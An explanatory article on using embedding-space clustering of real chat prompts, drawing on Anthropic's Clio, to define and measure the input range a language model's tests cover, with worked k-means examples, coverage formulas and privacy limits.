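# Clustering prompts in embedding space to define and test a language model's input range

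## Why define a range of prompts by clustering

A large language model takes in text, called a prompt, and writes text in reply. Users of a general chat assistant send almost any kind of prompt, such as a script that won't run, a question about a rash, or half a sonnet to finish. Clustering in embedding space sorts these prompts into groups. An encoder, itself a kind of model, turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts it treats as similar get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm then groups the lists. Developers already use such groups to find out what people do with chat assistants. A more ambitious proposal is to use the groups to define the range of inputs over which a model has been tested, so that the test results support a claim about how the model will behave in use. It is uncertain whether the groups are a sound enough basis for such a claim.

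Suppose a team runs such an assistant and tests it on 1,000 prompts, of which it handles 980 correctly. Next week users will send a million prompts, hardly any of which will match a test prompt word for word, so the team needs to know which of them the test results apply to. If the tests are mostly school mathematics and the users mostly want help with emails, the 98% mainly measures how well the assistant handles school mathematics. To find this out, the team needs a way to divide prompts into kinds and a count of how often each kind appears in the tests and in use.

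### The list that driving systems have

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since no test programme can include every road on every day. They define an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which they designed the system to work. The British Standards Institution's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) sorts these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic and the car's own speed. Each category contains named attributes such as road type, and many have units, such as lane width in metres, wind in metres per second and rain in millimetres per hour. One sample ODD allows motorways but no minor roads, and requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. Another, for a trial in a London park, allows wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h. The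 attributes can depend on each other, so a car might have a top speed of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain.

The ISO standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) later drew on this work, and regulators have also taken up the idea. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD by geography, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

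With such a list, anyone with a tape measure and a rain gauge can tell whether a road falls inside the ODD at a given time. Developers can derive test scenarios from the list. BSI also requires the system to monitor the attributes as it drives, so that it can stop safely or hand back control when conditions fall outside the ODD.

### Why free text resists one

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed operational design domains (ODDs) for all kinds of AI systems. She argued that evaluating the risks of general models is "intractable" without a defined operating range, because they have too many applications. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, also value ODDs, because they give the input space a structure in which developers can search systematically for weak points.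 But they say an equivalent is "practically impossible" to construct for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power base their safety cases on well-specified system boundaries, which generative AI lacks.

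The positions of Khlaaf and the Fraunhofer group around Mock are more similar than they first appear. Khlaaf would first select an application domain and then work out the conditions and risks within it, and Mock and colleagues also move testing to the level of the application. A tool that answers pharmacists' questions about drug interactions could probably have a written ODD, but the team with the general chat assistant has no narrower application to write one for.

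Some attributes of a prompt are easy to list, such as its language, its length and the number of previous turns in the conversation, but we don't know whether these are the right ones. Engineers include rain when they define a self-driving car's operating conditions because they know how it affects sensors and road grip. Nobody has a comparable theory of which properties of a prompt make a language model more likely to get it wrong. Topic may matter, but so may a false assumption halfway through the question, or a table that lost its columns when the user pasted it in. Topic also has no scale, unlike wind speed, and its possible values are unlimited.

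In practice, developers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and therefore depend on what their writers thought to ask. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their makers had defined in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that summarises real conversations, groups the summaries by their embeddings and only then gives each group a title. Run on a million conversations with the company's assistant, the system produced thousands of groups, including one for users who want the model to act as Dungeon Master in a tabletop role-playing game, a use that a committee listing operating conditions would probably miss.

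Learning the list from data is attractive for this reason, but it also changes what the list describes. Mock and colleagues meant the *possible* inputs to a model, whereas a learned list covers only the inputs that people in the sample sent. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and they found a different mix of uses in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-1M-Chat had more users probing the model's abilities and limits. A list learned from another team's sample therefore describes how the people in that sample used a model.

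### From three prompts to two regions

Take three prompts:

- x_1: "How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day?"
- x_2: "How much ibuprofen can I give my two-year-old?"
- x_3: "Write a birthday poem for my sister."

The encoder maps each prompt to a vector, called its embedding. Mock and colleagues note that real embeddings typically have at least 512 entries. Experiments have repeatedly found that distances between embeddings reflect differences in meaning. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses invented embeddings with two entries each: (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3).

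The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To compute it, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. All three vectors here have length 5, so the similarity between the two ibuprofen questions is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The first question's similarity to the poem is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and the second's is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28.

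Clustering turns these similarities into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, K, and the k-means algorithm, which Clio uses, looks for K centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. When all vectors have the same length, a smaller distance always means a higher cosine similarity, so both measures give the same neighbours. With K = 2, putting the ibuprofen questions together gives a total of 1, pairing the second question with the poem gives 18, and pairing the first with the poem gives 25. The two medical questions therefore form one group and the poem forms the other. If the analyst had chosen K = 3, each prompt would have had its own group.

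A new prompt joins the group whose centre is nearest to its embedding. All possible prompts assigned to the same centre form a *region*. The regions form a *partition*, which means that they don't overlap and that together they cover every possible prompt. Unlike an ODD, which has an outside where the car should stop, a partition leaves no prompt out. For example, if a request for a lasagne recipe has the embedding (5, 0), its squared distance is 10 from the poem centre and 14.5 from the ibuprofen centre, so it joins the poems although it has little to do with either group. The regions describe use but don't limit it unless the team adds a rule that rejects distant prompts.

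### Notation, and two older ideas

The symbols below keep the same meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | a prompt |
| e | the encoder; e(x) is the embedding of x |
| C_1, …, C_K | the K regions of a partition |
| P | traffic: the prompts that the deployed model receives, and the probability distribution they come from |
| Q | the test distribution, from which the test prompts come |
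| w_k | the traffic share of region C_k: the probability that a prompt from P falls in it |
| r_k | the failure rate in C_k: the probability that the model fails on a prompt from P, given that the prompt falls in C_k |

What counts as a failure depends on a grading rule that the team has to supply. Once it has one, the failure rate over all traffic is

w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_K r_K.

The raw score on a test set weights the regions by Q instead, so it can differ greatly from the failure rate on traffic. If traffic splits evenly between two regions with failure rates of 1% and 9%, the model fails on 5% of traffic. But if 900 of the 1,000 tests come from the easier region, the expected failure rate on the test set is 1.8%.

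Both parts of this sum come from ideas in software testing that predate chat assistants by decades. Testers have long divided a program's possible inputs into subdomains and tried a few inputs from each. If a program prices parcels by one rule below 2 kg and by another above, then a 0.5 kg parcel and a 1.5 kg parcel pass through the same lines of code, and a test of one is decent evidence about the other. Testers have long disagreed about whether dividing inputs this way works better than testing at random. The second idea is the operational profile, a table of how often each kind of input occurs in use. If nine parcels in ten weigh under 2 kg, a bug in the rule for lighter parcels will affect far more customers than a bug in the other rule. The traffic shares w_1 to w_K are an operational profile for prompts. The regions are meant to serve as subdomains, but no line of code in a language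 model corresponds to the region about ibuprofen, so testers lose their best reason for trusting that a few prompts represent the rest of their region.

Yu and colleagues give a small example of the weighting, using harm categories instead of learned regions. For each category, they multiply the share of harmful test prompts that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, did not refuse by the category's frequency in WildChat. The model's refusal rates were similar, at 97.8% for self-harm prompts and 95.1% for hate and toxicity prompts, but self-harm made up about 5 in 10,000 WildChat queries and hate and toxicity about 14 in 10,000. The products are therefore roughly 1 and 7 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the model refuses real users' prompts about self-harm as often as it refuses the benchmark's, which may not hold.

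Khlaaf has a more basic objection to failure rates. Safety engineers measure them for hardware, where parts break at random. Software failures are systematic. Each has a definite cause that only a design change removes, and measuring the failures as though they were random does little to uncover that cause. This objection can be partly answered, because the randomness in r_k comes mostly from not knowing which prompt users will send next. A systematic fault that one prompt in fifty triggers still produces a failure rate of 2%. But the team can't tell from that rate what the fault is or how much harm each failure does, and risk in Khlaaf's sense depends on severity as well as likelihood.

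### What a region needs before it can support a claim

Other people must be able to reproduce the definition of a range. Two inspectors with tape measures will agree on whether a lane is 3.7 metres wide, but two analysts will agree on whether a prompt belongs to region 212 only if they use the same encoder and cluster centres. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025), which uses clusters to find gaps in the tests of systems that answer from a store of documents, advises developers to standardise the encoder for this reason. Some encoders place related texts closer together than others do, so the same test set could show a gap under one encoder but not another. Even with the same encoder and centres, the analysts' agreement means little if a new sample of traffic would have put the boundaries elsewhere.

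A region must also contain tests. With 1,000 tests and 2,000 regions, at least half of the regions have none. Tests within a region can also be redundant. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) checked several popular benchmarks for clumping in embedding space with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strongly clustered ones. Every benchmark, or category within one, scored above 0.6. Near-duplicates inside a clump add little evidence after the first, so forty tests in a region may provide only as much evidence as five independent ones.

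The third requirement is *homogeneity*, which means the model must fail at about the same rate on all the prompts in a region. Otherwise, results on the tested prompts can't be generalized to the untested ones. The two ibuprofen questions had a similarity score of 0.96, yet a model could state the adult limit correctly and still get the toddler's dose wrong, because that dose depends on body weight. If all the tests in that region concern adults, a perfect score there is no evidence that the model can answer the parent's question. The encoder placed the two questions together because their texts are similar, without any data on how models answer them.

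There is some direct evidence that prompts can be close in embedding space without models performing similarly on them. *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (2025) took one task from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, and paired each question with its nearest neighbour in embedding space. It found no obvious relationship between how close the two questions were in embedding space and how similar models' results on them were. Because the questions all came from one task in one exam, the comparison concerns fine differences between similar items. It does not test whether coarse regions, such as prompts about poems and prompts about dosages, differ in failure rate, which they very plausibly do.

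Changing K makes some of these requirements easier to meet and others harder. With K = 1, the partition is perfectly reproducible and its only region holds all 1,000 tests, but it groups the poems with the dosages. With a large enough K, the prompts in each region are so alike that the model very likely treats them the same way, but nearly all the regions contain no tests, and most would change if a new sample of traffic were clustered. Whether some K in between meets all three requirements is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models and streams of traffic.

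## Building regions from a sample of real prompts

Besides the number of regions, an analyst chooses the sample of prompts, the text to embed, the encoder and the clustering algorithm. Each choice can change which prompts are grouped together. This section uses Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations, as its running example because it is one of the best-documented pipelines that cover all these steps on real traffic. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to study how people use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and to catch abuse, so some of their choices are less suited to defining a range for testing, which was not their aim.

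### The sample

Regions can only describe conversations in the sample. The main Clio results come from a million Claude.ai conversations between 17 and 24 October 2024, all from users on the Free and Pro plans. This leaves out business customers, including everyone who reaches the model through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. If a bank builds its customer-service bot on Claude, the model has to handle the customers' questions, but none of them are in the sample. Late October is also term time, so homework probably makes up a larger share of the sample than it would in August.

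Later samples have similar gaps. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups each used the system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The pilot again excluded business and API traffic, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). One group studied Claude Code, a programming tool, and its sample included only consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. People who refuse may use the tool for different work, but researchers can't tell from this sample.

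Attachments are another gap. A text encoder can't process a photograph, so the pipeline has to describe the image in words or drop it. Tamkin and colleagues mention "special handling" for such material without saying what it involves. If a pipeline drops images, the encoder receives "What is this on my arm?" without the photo of the rash.

The analyst also has to decide whether to sample conversations or replies. Suppose 900 users each ask one general question and get one reply, while 100 users each need 20 replies to fix a broken script. Coding then makes up 10% of conversations but 69% of replies (2,000 of 2,900). For their overview of usage, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random, so long and short ones counted equally. To compare languages, they drew replies at random and kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations. The traffic shares w_k are shares of prompts,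 and each prompt gets a reply, so a team that wants a failure rate per reply should sample replies and keep every one it draws.

A team without its own logs can use a public collection. WildChat contains about a million conversations with people who were given free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size and comes from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both, coding made up 15–25% of conversations, similar to its share on Claude.ai, but the other common uses differed.

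In the 2026 pilot, the outside researchers could not read Claude users' conversations, so they first tested their set-ups on WildChat, where they could check the results against the text. Anthropic found that some set-ups that worked well on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative use, sorted real Claude conversations into misleading categories. An analyst who tunes a pipeline on public data therefore needs to check it again on the traffic it is meant to describe. That check does not establish whether failure rates measured on WildChat carry over to a particular product.

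### The text to embed

Most conversations contain more than one message, so the analyst has to choose which text to embed for each conversation. The simplest choice is the user's last message, which keeps the user's exact words but loses the context. "Make it shorter" gets the same embedding whether "it" is a cover letter or a leaflet on drug side effects.

Embedding the whole conversation keeps the context, but much of the embedded text is then the assistant's. A conversation that moves from a tax return to holiday plans also gets a single embedding, which is probably between the two subjects and not very close to either.

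Clio embeds only a summary of each transcript. To produce the summary, a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the transcript and answers a question about it, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" It must answer in English, in at most two sentences, without personal details or proper nouns.

Summaries put long, messy conversations into a common form and remove much of the private information, but they also remove details that may affect whether a model answers correctly. In one of the WildChat examples that Tamkin and colleagues print, the user asks which option was "NOT an issue that the Colonists had with England". The summary mentions multiple-choice questions about colonial history but leaves out the "not", which is plausibly the part a model would get wrong. Another user asks in broken English how to reduce the load on a graphics processor, and the summary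 restates the request in fluent technical prose.

Summaries can also add details that aren't in the prompt. A third user asks for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and the summary lists time, money, rights and several others that the user never mentioned. These presumably come from the assistant's reply, so the same prompt could be assigned to a different region after a different reply, which is a problem if the regions are meant to describe inputs. A team that wants to place test prompts before any model has answered them should summarise only the user's side.

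The later steps can't restore details that the summary drops. If a model summarises both ibuprofen questions from the previous section as "The user asked about ibuprofen dosage", the summaries get identical embeddings, and no encoder or value of K can separate the question about the adult from the one about the toddler.

Human reviewers checked 200 of Clio's summaries. They judged 93% of the summaries accurate for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but the system assigns each one to a single region.

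The question a team asks the summarising model largely determines what the regions are about. Tamkin and colleagues note that asking about the user's prompting style, for example, would group the conversations differently. A team could instead ask what knowledge or skill a correct answer requires, which probably has more to do with why a model fails than the topic does.

But a badly worded question can produce misleading descriptions. During the pilot, Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected this had happened. The model also answers when the conversation offers no basis for an answer. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic's guidance, the question is about users' attitudes to running. The model might describe someone who asked for book recommendations as disliking running, since reading is a stationary activity. Anthropic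 advises researchers to allow an explicit "not applicable" answer.

### What the encoder keeps

Clio's encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, a small public model that turns each summary into 768 numbers. Its makers trained it on more than a billion pairs of related texts, such as a question with its answer or two wordings of the same question. Training adjusts the encoder so that the texts in a pair have more similar embeddings than texts from different pairs. The encoder therefore learns to keep what related texts share, mostly their subject, and to discard what varies between them, such as tone or word order. This training doesn't reward it for separating an easy question from a hard one on the same subject.

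The encoder also has a length limit. By default it cuts off its input after 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Tamkin and colleagues assume an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation in their cost estimates. If a user pastes in a contract and then asks about clause 40, a direct embedding would represent the contract's opening paragraphs and leave out the question. Two-sentence summaries fit easily within the limit.

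The encoder learned mainly from English text, so English summaries also avoid the need to embed languages it handles less well. But a question in Georgian can then fall in the same region as its English equivalent, and many models answer less reliably in languages for which they had little training data. Clio records each conversation's language as a separate attribute, which a team could use to divide each region by language before measuring failures, though this would create more regions to test.

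An encoder may also keep features that an analyst doesn't want. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took prompts from five domains (business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing), with one collection for each domain, and trained a classifier to predict the domain from the embedding. They measured its macro-F1, which combines the share of a domain's prompts that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that domain that are correct, then averages over the domains. The score was 0.97 on unseen prompts from the same five collections, which suggests that embeddings separate the domains almost perfectly.

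They then tested the classifier on a different collection for each domain, and the score fell to 0.74, where guessing would give 0.20. A classifier trained on both sets of collections scored 0.96, so the new prompts weren't inherently harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the embeddings contain signals specific to each collection. The first classifier had recognized medical prompts partly by the way one medical collection presents its questions.

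Some of the drop reflects real differences in content, because the two creative-writing collections contain different kinds of task. Formatting also contributes, at least for a second type of classifier that used grammar and layout instead of embeddings. Its score on the new collections rose from 0.53 to 0.61 when Zhang and colleagues removed eight formatting features.

When a team clusters its test questions together with its traffic, exam-style questions with four lettered options may form their own regions because of their layout, even when users ask about the same subjects in plain sentences. Summarising both sets with the same model should reduce this problem by removing most of the layout.

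### Dividing the embeddings

The k-means algorithm starts with K centres, often K points from the sample. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until no point changes region. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between points and their centres, so the process always stops.

The algorithm can stop before it finds the best regions. For example, suppose K = 2 and four prompts have embeddings at the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2). The best regions are the left pair and the right pair, with a total squared distance of 4. But if the provisional centres are (3, 0) and (3, 2), the bottom corners are closest to the first and the top corners to the second. Each centre is already the mean of its pair, so the algorithm stops with a total of 36. Analysts usually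 run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

Even the best solution handles rare topics badly. Suppose a sample contains 5,000 requests for recipes and 50 questions about insulin pumps, and one centre is left to place. Placing it among the insulin questions might reduce the squared distance of each by 0.5, or 25 in total. Using it to divide the recipes might reduce the squared distance of each by only 0.02, but the total would be 100. The algorithm therefore divides the recipes and leaves the insulin questions in a region with prompts on another topic, although a wrong answer about an insulin pump could do far more harm than a wrong answer about a recipe.

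Density-based methods approach the problem differently. HDBSCAN, the best known of them, looks for areas where points lie close together and leaves isolated points unassigned:

1. For each point, it measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest neighbour. This is short in a crowded area and long in an empty one.
2. It redefines the distance between two points as the largest of three numbers: the ordinary distance and the neighbour distance of each point. Isolated points thereby move further away from everything.
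3. It joins points in order of increasing distance, which produces a tree of ever larger groups.
4. It prunes branches that contain fewer points than a minimum size, and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of distances. The remaining points belong to no group.

The analyst sets the minimum group size, and the number of groups follows from the data. Fifty insulin questions could form their own group if they lie close together. But the groups no longer partition the prompts, because some prompts belong to no region. If 30% of traffic is unassigned, the team can't drop it from the weighted sum w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K. It has to treat the unassigned prompts as an extra region and test them. This region is likely to be the least homogeneous, since its prompts have only their distance from everything else in common.

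Density-based methods also work best when the data has dense clumps, and prompts may not form many. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as fundamentally continuous, and report that k-means works "surprisingly well" for marking out neighbourhoods among them. Zhang and colleagues found little separation between regions when they applied k-means with K = 7 to seven prompt collections. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to the other points in its own region, a, with its average distance to the points in the nearest other region, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so a point with a = 0.97 and b = 1.00 scores 0.03. The average in their data was also 0.03, where 1 would mean complete separation.

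When prompts are spread continuously through the embedding space, the boundaries between regions are partly a matter of convenience, like those between postcodes. The regions can still be useful, just as postcodes can predict a good deal about the people who live in them. But since no gap in the data justifies the boundaries, the regions are worth using only if they predict how the model behaves.

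Agglomerative clustering builds a tree of regions. It starts with each prompt in its own region and repeatedly merges the two closest regions until only one is left. The analyst can then cut the tree at any level, so they don't have to choose a single level of detail in advance. The method is hard to scale because a million prompts have about 500 billion pairwise distances.

Language models can also guide the grouping. In *CLUSTERLLM*, Zhang, Wang and Shang (2023) found texts that lay between several clusters and asked ChatGPT which of two other texts each one matched better in topic, intent or whatever else the user cared about. About a thousand answers were enough to retrain the encoder. They then took pairs of texts from the points where a hierarchy merges two groups and asked ChatGPT whether each pair belonged together. They cut the hierarchy at the level that agreed best with the answers.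 The procedure cost about $0.60 per dataset.

The gains varied widely. With one encoder and the correct number of groups supplied, the share of texts placed in the right group rose from 59.9% to 69.1% for customers' banking questions, but only from 22.1% to 22.7% for texts grouped by emotion. The method is attractive for testing because the analyst can choose what question to ask about the prompts. Asking whether two prompts need the same knowledge to answer might produce more useful regions than asking whether they share a topic, though the experiments did not try this.

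### How many regions, and what to call them

Clio's number of clusters, K, depends on the size of the sample and can run to many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret because someone running many accounts could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed without forming its own cluster. This precaution is sensible, but it means that nobody outside Anthropic can rebuild the regions. A team that wants others to rely on its partition would have to disclose K and the cluster centres, at least to an auditor.

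Testing also calls for fewer regions than exploration. A team that runs 1,000 tests and wants at least 20 in every region can have at most 50 regions. Clio's cost estimate assumes 1,000 base regions for 100,000 conversations, which would leave the team one test per region.

One solution is to build small regions first and then combine them. In Clio, a language model repeatedly sorts the regions into broader groups, reducing their number by the same factor each time. For example, with 1,000 base regions, 10 top-level groups and three levels in total, the factor is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 groups. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering for this step and preferred the language model's results.

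The top-level groups can be very broad. In the WildChat examples, the question about metaphysics and the one about the graphics processor both fall under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A single failure rate for that group would combine two largely unrelated skills.

A language model also names the regions. For each region, it reads 50 summaries from inside and 50 of the closest ones from outside, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The outside summaries help it find what is distinctive about the region. The names don't affect which conversations belong to a base region, but they do affect the broader groups, because the model sorts base regions by their names and descriptions without rereading the conversations.

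The instructions for naming groups also slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic warns that a name can sound more serious than the typical conversation in the group. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Someone who writes test prompts from the names alone would probably write more extreme prompts than users send. It is safer to start from actual conversations in the region, or from their summaries when privacy rules prevent that.

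Anthropic goes further and advises researchers not to use cluster sizes to measure how common an activity is. Differences in size may come from random variation in the summaries, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommends a classifier with fixed categories instead. This advice counts against using the traffic shares w_k, since they are cluster sizes. A team can reduce the problem by running the clustering once, freezing the centres and counting how many new prompts fall nearest to each, so that the frozen regions act as fixed categories. The team still can't conclude that 3% of users want legal advice because a region with that title holds 3% of traffic.

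### What Clio's tests measured

The whole pipeline is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, using 2024 prices:

| Step | Model or method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise each conversation | Claude 3 Haiku | $45.00 |
| Embed the summaries and cluster them | all-mpnet-base-v2, k-means | not in the estimate |
| Name the regions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.75 |
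| Build the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.06 |

Summaries account for 92% of the total cost, so a team that embedded users' messages directly would pay very little. The later step of having people write and grade tests for each region is more expensive.

To test whether Clio finds the right groups, Tamkin and colleagues generated conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a Claude model divide each into narrower subjects and write prompts on them. The model varied the prompts' length, tone and language and continued each one as a conversation. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the categories. It then received the list of categories and assigned each cluster to the best-matching one. It placed 94% of the conversations in the correct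 category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

This is good evidence that the steps work together and that summarising in English doesn't ruin the results for other languages, but much weaker evidence about performance on real traffic. Each synthetic chat was generated from a single topic, whereas roughly one real conversation in ten covers several. A Claude model wrote the chats and other Claude models summarised and sorted them, so the test contained little of the slang, pasted text and half-finished thoughts that people send. Accuracy was also lower, at 84%, on a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of this to poorer synthetic data, since the model wrote evasively about these subjects, and part to overlap between the categories.

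The scoring was also coarse. A chat counted as correct if its cluster ended up in the right one of 20 categories, even if the cluster itself was badly drawn. A cluster that mixed adult and toddler doses would have scored perfectly as long as it was placed under health. When Clio created its own top-level categories, the results were mostly sensible, but many chats about geopolitics ended up in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

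In a manual review that was closer to real use, reviewers examined 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters, about half of them from ordinary Claude.ai conversations and the rest from flagged content. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, and these misplacements were often subtle. But the reviewers checked whether each conversation matched its cluster's title, not whether Claude answered the conversations in a cluster equally well, which is what homogeneity requires. Anthropic has since added that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topic. Nobody had validated clusters based on the model's behaviour or the user's emotions in the same way.

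### Privacy and what teams can publish

Region summaries are meant to let outsiders learn about traffic without reading anyone's conversations. In Clio, the summarising model leaves out personal details, the system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the final descriptions. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

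Studies in 2026 suggest that such protections help but don't guarantee privacy. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and clustered them. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, they included planted strings for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically deleting recognisable identifiers reduced the measured leaks to zero. Clio's summaries paraphrase instead of quoting, so the first result applies mainly to simpler systems. Deleting identifiers also doesn't protect a person whom a summary describes without naming.

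Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could use cluster summaries from a local copy of Clio to recover private medical details for up to 65% of synthetic target chats. They also found that automated privacy checks missed major leaks. Anthropic commissioned an audit of the data from its 2026 pilot. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit rules out their attack. They argue that privacy protections like Clio's need formal guarantees and name Urania as a system that has them.

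Stronger protection makes the list of regions less detailed. In Mehta's experiment, the minimum cluster size cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, although the remaining clusters still contained 1,699 of the 1,835 planted strings. The removed clusters probably held only a small fraction of the conversations. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so unrelated activities can share a description. It also plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially.

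A team can still test small regions internally and publish only the larger ones, but then readers of the published list can't tell whether the team tested the insulin questions, or even whether its sample contained any.

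## Measuring how much of the traffic a test set covers

A team with a fixed set of regions can run its test prompts through the same steps as its traffic and count how many land in each region. Coverage is the share of traffic that falls in regions with enough tests. Let t_k be the number of tests in region C_k, and let m be the smallest number that the team accepts as enough. Then

coverage = w_1·[t_1 ≥ m] + w_2·[t_2 ≥ m] + … + w_K·[t_K ≥ m],

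where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose that traffic divides into four regions and the team has 1,000 tests:

| Region | Traffic share | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| C_1 | 50% | 600 |
| C_2 | 30% | 300 |
| C_3 | 15% | 100 |
| C_4 | 5% | 0 |

With a minimum of 100 tests, every region except C_4 qualifies, so coverage is 50 + 30 + 15 = 95%.

The minimum number of tests per region should depend on what the team wants to learn about that region. A model that fails on 45% of a region's prompts still has about a 5% chance of passing five randomly chosen tests, since 0.55^5 ≈ 0.05, so five passes rule out very little. With 100 tests, a model with a 3% failure rate has the same chance of passing them all, so 100 passes make a failure rate much above 3% unlikely.

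The formula treats a region with 99 tests as uncovered, but it would count C_1 in full with 100 tests instead of 600. It also doesn't account for tests in a region that are near-copies of each other. Every prompt counts equally, so the result is the same whether the missing 5% is birthday poems or questions about insulin pumps.

A team can account for severity by weighting the regions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures the uncovered share of use, which falls in states with too few samples, and multiplies each state's share by a risk weight. Its example uses data from a wrist-worn motion sensor and requires 150 samples per state. Climbing stairs (8.0% of the data) and forward falls (7.3%) both have fewer than that. With weights of 0.6 for stairs and 1.0 for falls, they contribute 0.048 and 0.073 to the total. The weights are invented, and a team would have to justify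 its own.

### How the figure depends on K and the minimum

Now suppose C_1 is split into ten cells, each with 5% of traffic, and that six of them hold 100 tests each while the other four hold none. The six tested cells contribute 30%, so coverage is 30 + 30 + 15 = 75%. The tests are the same as before, but the four untested cells hold 20% of traffic, which had counted as covered only because of tests elsewhere in C_1.

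| Minimum tests per region | Coverage with 4 regions | Coverage with 13 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 100 | 95% | 75% |
| 200 | 80% | 30% |
| 400 | 50% | 0% |

If the minimum number of tests per region, m, is fixed, splitting a region can never raise coverage, because any part with enough tests came from a region that also had enough. Increasing the number of regions, K, therefore usually lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, though it occasionally raises it slightly because separate k-means runs don't split each other's regions neatly. With K = 1, any test set with at least m tests has 100% coverage. With 1,000 regions of equal traffic share and m = 100, a set of 1,000 tests can cover at most ten regions, or 1% of traffic. A claim of "95% coverage" therefore means little unless it also gives K and m.

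Smaller regions need about the same minimum number of tests as larger ones, because the precision of a measured failure rate depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on the region's share of traffic. If a team needs 100 tests to measure C_1's failure rate precisely enough to be useful, it needs about 100 for each cell that it wants to report on separately.

Published figures vary just as much. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in two ways on NFCorpus, a standard test of medical search with 323 queries and about 3,600 documents. They grouped the terms in the documents into clusters. About 51% of the clusters had at least one query, but only 11% of the documents were in clusters with five or more queries. The difference in the minimum number of queries doesn't explain the whole gap, because the first figure counts clusters and the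 second counts documents.

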